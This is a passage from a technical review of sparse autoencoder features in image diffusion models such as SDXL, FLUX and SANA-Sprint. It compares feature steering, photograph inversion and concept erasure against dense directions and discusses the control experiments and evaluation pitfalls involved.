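More importantly, the edit does not use the SAE's decoder direction. The feature determines where the shift is strong, and the learned column $w_i$ determines what the shift adds. A smile could therefore come mainly from training $w_i$ with CLIP, even if the feature represented something else about faces. Repeating the procedure with a randomly chosen feature and a newly trained column would test this.

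A separate test supports a weaker connection between the features and the attributes. Using only the top feature, a classifier recognised the attributes with 66% to 76% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 16 features, accuracy was 99% for smiling, but 82% for big noses and 86% for youth. The paper's text gives accuracy above 93% for all attributes with 16 features, but its table contradicts this. Each group of features therefore contains information about its attribute, but a single feature is a rather poor detector.

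### Inversion with text features in FLUX

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) used both inversion and an SAE with FLUX, but they trained the SAE on text. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 300 are active for each T5 token. To make a direction for laughing, they compared the features for 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". They kept the features that increased most and combined the results into one direction. Adding it to the token "woman" makes the woman laugh without changing other people in the picture.

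For photographs, they first found the noise with Uni-Inv, an inversion method for flow models, and then changed the text tokens during generation. They show successful edits of expression and age but give no success rates for photographs. Their main evaluation covers 432 edits of 63 generated pictures. In a user study, participants preferred the results overall to those of four other methods in 70% to 93% of comparisons.

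This method can't show which visual features a photograph activates, because it never encodes image activations with the SAE. It also needs a prompt that describes the photograph, so that there is a token to change. In one of the failures, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, which could be due to the text features or to FLUX itself.

No published study seems to have inverted photographs in SDXL or FLUX, read SAE features from the image activations and then changed those features. The procedure below is therefore a proposal.

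### A procedure for SDXL and FLUX

The SDXL base model would be a sensible place to start. It can take 50 small steps, which SDXL Turbo can't, and the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo still reconstruct its activations. FLUX.1 dev is the corresponding choice for FLUX, since features learned from FLUX.1 schnell could steer it. The procedure would be as follows:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent and invert it under an empty prompt with fixed-point iteration or a higher-order solver. Save the latent at every step.
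2. Run the ordinary sampler from the recovered noise, again with an empty prompt, and decode the result.
3. During this run, record the activations that the SAE was trained on and encode them, which gives the active features for every patch and step.
4. Choose features from a region, such as the fur of a photographed fox, and run the sampler again from the same noise. At the chosen steps, add or subtract multiples of their decoder directions.
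5. Compare the new picture with the one from step 2.

Reading the features in step 3 is safer than reading them during inversion. DDIM inversion either gives the network a latent with less noise than the stated noise level or evaluates the network at the wrong end of the step, so the network's activations may differ from those in ordinary generation.

FLUX.1 dev takes the guidance value as an input, so the inversion and the later runs need to use the same value. Even with an empty prompt, FLUX's text stream contains padding tokens, which can pick up information about the photograph. The active features would still be independent of any caption, but they might depend on the text stream.

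### What to compare the edit with

The run without edits is the baseline for every later picture, which separates the effect of the features from the inversion error. Comparing this run with the photograph's decoded latent, rather than the photograph itself, measures the inversion error without the image autoencoder's error. If the run has already changed the fox's face, a further change to the face is weak evidence of what the chosen feature does.

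To test how much the features depend on the prompt, a researcher could reuse the latents saved from the empty-prompt inversion. The network would process each latent twice, once with the caption "a fox" and once with an empty prompt. Because both passes would start from the same latent, any difference in the features would come from the prompt. Inverting the photograph again with the caption would change the latents as well as the prompt. For SDXL, the researcher would take the features directly from the pass with the caption, without guidance.

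The third comparison uses random features. Adding almost any large enough vector can alter a picture, as the factors of −60 and −80 in the FLUX experiments suggest, so a random feature should add a vector of the same length as the supposed fur feature does, at the same patches and steps. The random features should preferably also be active somewhere in the photograph, since a feature for printed text would be an unusually weak comparison in a picture of a forest. If the random features remove the fur as often as the supposed fur features do, the features' names don't explain why the fur disappears.

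Researchers should compare inversion with plain noising, which blends the photograph's latent with random noise at each noise level. They can run the network once on each blend and average the features over several noise samples. Because the added noise is random, it can't contain an outline of the photograph. Plain noising also matches how SDXL and FLUX received real images during training. If both methods find the same features, plain noising is enough for reading them.

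Noising has a serious disadvantage for changing features. SDEdit, an early editing method, adds noise to a picture and then denoises it with a new prompt. If it adds little noise, the layout is already fixed when denoising begins, but if it adds a lot, the regenerated picture may no longer show the same subject, which leaves no stable baseline for measuring an edit.

PIEBench's masks and edit types would be useful for all these comparisons. The edited region and the background should have separate scores, each relative to the run without edits. Trying a range of strengths would also show whether the chosen features produce a larger intended change than random features do for the same amount of background change.

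### How the inverted photograph could mislead

If the inverted noise already contains the fox's outline, a feature active along that outline may appear to predict the layout when it is only detecting the outline. Tinaz and colleagues read a rough layout from the first denoising step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they started from random noise. The outline could also interfere with edits. Suppressing fox features and adding cat features might produce a cat in the exact shape of the fox, or no cat at all, even if the same edit works from random noise.

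Gaussian corrections may not solve this. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, methods that push the noise towards a Gaussian distribution had nearly the same errors as similar methods that don't. Mixing a little fresh noise into the inverted latent would be a useful check. If a feature disappears while the photograph stays recognisable, the feature probably depends on details of the inversion.

The SAE may also work less well on inverted photographs, which differ in source, prompt, noise and number of steps from the one-step generated pictures it was trained on. It will still return its strongest features for each patch, even when they describe the patch poorly. Comparing explained variance at each step with that for generated pictures would reveal a general mismatch, but not whether the part the SAE fails to reconstruct matters for an edit.

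An empty prompt also makes editing harder. Shabalin and colleagues found that features in FLUX often needed a related prompt to have an effect. If an edit fails, the feature may be too weak without a prompt, the inverted noise may be keeping the image from changing, or the feature may be mislabeled. Repeating the edit with a matching prompt and with ordinary noise would help distinguish these explanations.

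The best first test would use generated pictures, whose starting noise is known, instead of photographs. A researcher could generate pictures under an empty prompt, record their features, invert the pictures and record the features again. Any difference between the two sets would come from the inversion. The researcher could then make the same feature edits from the true noise and from the recovered noise. If an edit works only from the true noise, its failure on a photograph is more likely to come from the inversion than from the feature.

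## What steering and erasing features shows about them

Adding a feature that is active on roses doesn't necessarily make roses appear in the picture. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder determines which direction the feature adds to the activations, but training only requires that the two together reconstruct the activations well. Later layers may not respond to that direction, may respond only when other features are also active, or may use it for something else. For instance, the "dog" feature that Mazur and colleagues found in FLUX.1 may help prevent cats from appearing.

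The same gap exists in language models. *D-Scope* cites 2025 work by Arad and colleagues, which distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering.

*D-Scope* also tested one feature only as a detector. It took an SAE for SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, and searched the SAE's 18,432 features for the one that best separated 77 labelled pictures into nude and non-nude. It then tested this feature, number 4867, on 118 new pictures. When a nude picture was compared with a non-nude one, the feature was more active on the nude one about 98% of the time. The feature therefore detects nudity very well, but *D-Scope* didn't change its activation, so the result doesn't show whether SANA-Sprint uses the feature to draw nudity.

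### Retrieving a feature with a text query

The main experiment in *D-Scope* tests whether the images that activate a feature predict what the feature produces. The researchers trained 150 SAEs on the residual streams of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two one-step models with 0.6 billion parameters each. The SAEs cover five layers, five ways of preparing the input or the starting bias, and three types of SAE. The types are TopK (with 64 active features), L1 (which penalises the sum of the activations) and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature). The steering experiments use the 30 SAEs from layer 14.

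To make the features searchable, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures. For each feature, they took the 64 pictures with the highest activations and cut out a small patch around the most active position in each. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space much as CLIP does, turned the patches into embeddings. A weighted average of these embeddings represents the feature:

$$v_i = \text{normalise}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\Big)$$

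Here $e_{ij}$ is the embedding of patch $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, and normalising scales the result to length 1. The search excludes features active in fewer than 64 pictures. Direct retrieval picks the feature whose $v_i$ is closest to the embedding of a query such as "red dress".

The feature closest to the embedding of "red dress" may respond to dresses of any colour, so contrastive retrieval subtracts the embedding of "dress" before searching. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one for dresses and one for red, with "red dress" at (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" at (1, 0). Direct retrieval gives a score of 0.8 to a dress feature at (1, 0) and 0.6 to a red feature at (0, 1). Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after normalising, so the red feature now scores 0.95 and the dress feature −0.32.

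The researchers add the chosen feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat u$, at every denoising step:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

The mask $M_p$ is 1 for positions on the object and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$ in unmodified pictures. $\rho$ is the strength, so at $\rho = 0.1$ the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

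### How well does one retrieved feature steer?

The benchmark covers 100 changes of colour, material, pattern, appearance or state, such as making a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella. Each change has ten prompts, giving 1,000 cases. Half the prompts don't specify the property being changed, and half specify a conflicting one. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. LPIPS measures how much the rest of the picture changes.

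For comparison, the researchers computed a dense direction for each case. They generated a second picture from a prompt for the desired result, using the same noise, and took the difference between the two pictures' average activations in the object's region. They applied this direction with the same mask and strengths. The table gives gains in thousandths, followed by the change outside the object. The third model, SANA, is the multi-step teacher of SANA-Sprint and uses SANA-Sprint's SAEs.

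| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the desired result | 37.9 / 0.393 | 36.4 / 0.290 | 39.3 / 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 / 0.147 | 29.0 / 0.060 | 34.8 / 0.219 |
| One retrieved feature, best SAE | 33.4 / 0.166 | 22.6 / 0.054 | 30.0 / 0.242 |

The best retrieved features reach 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain. Contrastive retrieval reaches 79%, 69% and 82% on average over the 15 SAEs for each model.

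These figures are inflated because the researchers tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 in every case and reported only the highest gain. The weakest setting probably changes the picture very little, so the highest of the ten gains will rarely be far below zero, even for a useless direction. The dense direction benefits from the same selection, but the ratio between the two gains can still be distorted. If selection added 10 points to both gains on SANA-Sprint, the gains without it would be 23.4 and 28.8, a ratio of 81%. Testing random features would show how large this effect is, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

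Comparing direct and contrastive retrieval is more informative because both get ten attempts. Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain for all 15 SAEs on each model. It raised the average from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 on Nitro-1-PixArt. The choice of feature therefore matters, and the patches that activate a feature help to predict its effect. They are less useful for predicting side effects. Contrastive retrieval reduced the change outside the object for 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 on SANA.

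Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, but an object's state or shape was harder. The edits start from a picture that already contains the right object, which may be why they can work against the prompt. In FLUX.1 schnell, by contrast, steering with features often worked only on related prompts. *D-Scope* tested neither SDXL nor FLUX, so it is unclear how well its retrieval method would work on them.

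### Good reconstruction doesn't predict good steering

One TopK SAE for layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt explains 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were active over the last 256,000 training vectors. Of 184 features sampled from it, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 test pictures. Starting an SAE's bias at the average activation, as Simon and colleagues recommend, increased the share of active features in every comparison, but only to 7.4% for this SAE.

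At layer 14, where the steering took place, using more features didn't guarantee better steering either. These are four of the SAEs for Nitro-1-PixArt:

| SAE | Variance explained | Features in use | Searchable features | Gain, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 93.5% | 8.7% | 1,583 | 22.6 |
| L1, bias starts at the average | 92.7% | 37.8% | 6,983 | 21.7 |
| TopK, bias starts at the average | 97.3% | 95.5% | 18,189 | 18.5 |
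| JumpReLU | 96.1% | 3.6% | 645 | 17.6 |

The plain L1 SAE steers best in this group despite having less than a tenth as many searchable features as the TopK SAE. Having very few searchable features does seem to hurt steering, since the three SAEs with the fewest were also the worst at it on every model. Once an SAE has enough of them, feature quality probably matters more than number. A TopK SAE might split "red" into many narrow features, none of which makes a whole dress red, but *D-Scope* doesn't test this.

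### Erasing styles and objects

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAE features to stop a model from drawing selected concepts. They worked with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that comes with the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and can draw its 50 styles and 20 objects. They removed transformer blocks one at a time to find the one that mattered most for styles and the one that mattered most for objects. They then trained an SAE on each block's activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active per patch.

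To find the features for a concept $c$, such as Van Gogh's style, they ranked features much as RIEBench does. Each feature's score is its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept minus its share on pictures without it, calculated separately at each step. Styles needed only one feature at each step, and objects needed 1.9 on average.

During generation, they change a selected feature's activation $s_i$ wherever it exceeds the feature's average over all the pictures:

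$$s_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,s_i$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activation on pictures with the concept. For styles, $\gamma$ is −1. If the feature's activation averages 2 on Van Gogh pictures and is currently 3, the new value is −6. The method therefore pushes the picture away from the style instead of just removing it. For objects, $\gamma$ was tuned separately, from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats.

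The benchmark measures how often classifiers no longer recognise the unwanted concept, how often they still recognise other concepts of the same kind, and how often they still recognise concepts of the other kind. The percentages are from the January 2025 preprint. The ESD and SalUn methods retrain the diffusion model.

| Method | Styles: removed / other styles kept / objects kept | Objects: removed / other objects kept / styles kept |
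|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 / 98.7 / 98.1 | 84.2 / 90.1 / 76.8 |
| ESD | 98.6 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 55.8 / 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 / 90.4 / 95.1 | 86.9 / 96.4 / 99.6 |

Reversing one feature removed a style and left almost everything else recognisable, which is strong evidence that the selected features matter for styles. The features could also produce the intended styles when Cywiński and Deja added them to generations with an empty prompt, at least in the selected examples they show.

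Erasing objects has larger side effects. After an object was erased, the classifier recognised the style of only 76.8% of pictures, and SalUn did better on all three measures. The large multipliers used for some objects may be part of the reason.

The style features also depend on the SAE's training data. Its training prompts named every style and object in the benchmark. When Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on only half of the styles, it removed those styles 99.8% of the time but the others only 51.0% of the time. Erasing a style left out of training also damaged the other styles more, and they were still recognisable in only 67.4% of pictures.

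### Erasing a style with the wrong feature

A style can disappear because a feature was responsible for it, or because the edit damaged the picture. *D-Scope* separates these explanations with a useful control. The researchers used a similar method to suppress ten styles, changing one feature per style. They then repeated each test with the feature and settings for a different style. The table shows two SAEs for each model, with all figures in per cent:

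| Model and SAE | Style removed | Removed with the wrong feature | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK | 53.8 | 3.5 | 96.4 | 92.5 |
| SANA-Sprint, L1 | 89.0 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 57.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU, bias starts at the average | 44.0 | 1.2 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU, normalised input | 86.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 73.5 |

On SANA-Sprint, the L1 SAE removes more styles than the TopK SAE, but using the wrong L1 feature also removes the style in half of the pictures. The TopK SAE's effect is specific to the chosen feature. Cywiński and Deja don't report a wrong-feature control. Other styles are still recognized at a high rate in their benchmark, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for their style results, but it is harder to rule out for objects.

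The averages combine very different results for different styles. On SANA-Sprint, the TopK SAE removed mosaics and Van Gogh's style from every picture, but it removed neon lines from only 2.5%. The SAE chosen for Nitro-1-PixArt removed neon lines from 90% and mosaics from 32.5%. When removal fails, the model may still have features for the style, because the style may be spread over several features or arise in another layer.

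### Steering the prompt's side of the network

Konovalova and colleagues steer FLUX.1 without an SAE, mainly by changing its text stream. To build a direction for Snoopy, they take 20 neutral prompts and make a second version of each that adds "with Snoopy". They run both versions and average the differences between the text activations after each of the 19 double-stream blocks. This gives a separate direction $v$ for every block and text position. To suppress the concept, they subtract a multiple of the direction from each text activation $X$ and restore the activation's original length:

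$$\tilde X = X - \alpha v, \qquad X' = \lVert X\rVert\,\frac{\tilde X}{\lVert\tilde X\rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ depends on how closely the prompt matches the concept and on a classifier's estimate of whether the activations still contain the concept. The method also shifts the pooled CLIP embedding.

Erasing Snoopy from FLUX.1 schnell lowered the CLIP similarity between the images and Snoopy from 28.0 to 14.4, while the scores for five other subjects fell by no more than 1.3. Prompts for "Charlie Brown's dog" also stopped producing the character, so the method does more than block a word. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 105 exposed body parts, down from 612, and general image quality hardly changed.

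Steering the text stream in only the first two of four steps reduced the similarity to Snoopy to 18.8, compared with 18.7 for steering in all four. Steering it in only the last two steps gave 26.5, the same as changing only the pooled embedding. The larger effect of early steering agrees with the attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, in which the text stream's influence falls sharply after the first step.

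Other methods change the text embeddings before they reach the diffusion model. According to *D-Scope*, Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025) controls generation through sparse codes of text embeddings. SAEdit applies the same idea to FLUX's T5 encoder.

Steering on the text side shows that the encoded prompt contains a direction for a concept and that the image depends on that direction. It can also show when the dependence ends. But it reveals little about how the diffusion model represents the image. If strengthening a text feature for roses produces a rose, the model may have responded as it would to the word "rose", and its image activations could represent the flower with one feature or with hundreds.

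This distinction is less clear in FLUX, because its text stream also takes in information about the picture. Konovalova and colleagues compute their directions at the first step, when the latent contains only noise, so the directions probably reflect the prompt more than the picture. A researcher could connect the two sides by steering the text stream and recording which SAE features in the image stream change. Those features would depend on the concept in the prompt, though some might represent its consequences, such as the doghouse under Snoopy.

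Steering at text positions is hard to confine to one area of the image, because a text position has no fixed place in it. When Konovalova and colleagues suppressed glasses, hats and smiles at the highest strength they tested, these attributes still appeared in 49.1% of pictures, and the rest of the picture differed from the original by an LPIPS of 0.535.

### Do SAE features steer better than simple directions?

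When the only goal is to control a picture, the evidence favours simple directions. The dense direction in *D-Scope* had a higher gain than the best SAE feature on all three models, and on two of them it also changed the rest of the picture less. In the revised results of RIEBench, dense steering did about as well as SAE features. *D-Scope* also cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for language models, in which prompting and simple baselines outperformed the SAE methods. Konovalova and colleagues get strong results on FLUX.1 from as few as 20 pairs of prompts.

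Unlike dense directions, SAE features don't require researchers to list the concepts beforehand. Surkov and colleagues found a feature in SDXL Turbo for the left edge of the main object, and probably nobody would have thought to compute a dense direction for that. Researchers can also look at the patches that activate a feature before using it, and may notice that a supposed rose feature responds to red petals in general.

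This advantage is smaller when the SAE is used to erase a known concept. Cywiński and Deja needed labelled pictures to choose their features, and could have computed a simple direction from the same pictures. Their training prompts also named all the concepts they later erased. The retrieval method in *D-Scope* avoids labels for individual features, although it relies on SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text.

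The dense direction in *D-Scope* has its own advantage, because the researchers compute it separately for each case from a picture of the desired result. A fairer comparison would use a single direction for "red", averaged over many pairs of pictures and then tested on new ones. If that direction worked as well as the SAE features, the argument for SAEs would be that they help researchers discover and inspect features, rather than that they give better control.

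A simple direction can be effective even if it mixes several concepts. Konovalova and colleagues found that their directions for different kinds of inappropriate content had an average cosine similarity of 0.886, so the directions for violence and hate, for example, are nearly the same. They conclude that removing all the categories together mostly moves the activations along one shared axis. Part of the similarity may come from the prompts, since the prompts for every category were the same base prompts with a comma and a short phrase added.

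If a direction that mixes several concepts can steer, then successful steering with an SAE feature shows only that the later layers respond to that direction in a particular way, not that the network uses the feature as a unit. Evidence that the effect is specific, such as the control with the wrong style's feature, strengthens the case for the feature being a unit, but a well-chosen dense direction might pass that test too.

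### When a successful edit misleads

Large edits can take activations outside the range of ordinary generation, as can the extreme factors in the FLUX.1 circuit experiments. At $\rho = 1$ in *D-Scope*, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, their sum is 41% longer than the original activation and points 45° away from it. At $\rho = 1.5$, the sum is 80% longer and points 56° away.

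Konovalova and colleagues restore the activation's original length after steering, but this solves only part of the problem. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the method subtracts a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. After rescaling, only 3.2 of the original 10 remains and the rest points along the steering direction, so most of what the activation contained is lost. When Konovalova and colleagues didn't limit the steering strength, erasing nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture.

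None of the three studies tests whether its steered activations stay in the normal range. One check would be to cap each feature at the highest activation it reaches in ordinary pictures. Another would be to compare later layers' activations with those from unmodified generations.

The model that scores the pictures can also give a high score to the wrong change. In *D-Scope*, SigLIP 2 retrieves the feature, selects the strength and scores the result, so any bias it has affects all three stages. The crop around the object includes some background, so red light behind a dress could raise the score for "red dress". *D-Scope* also shows pictures in which mosaic structure or brushwork is still visible although the classifier no longer recognises the style.

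Classifiers can also label an object as present when it is missing. Cywiński and Deja tested object erasure with prompts optimised to bring the object back. Many attacks succeeded according to the classifier's labels, but the objects were still missing from the examples they show. The erased pictures often contained no recognisable object, so the classifier's labels were almost random and sometimes matched the erased object. The attacks raised CLIP similarity to the object's name only from 0.233 to 0.240.

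Using one model to choose the strength and another to score the result would prevent some of these errors. The strength should also be chosen on a separate set of pictures, since choosing it on the test pictures favours strengths that score well by chance, even if the judge is accurate.
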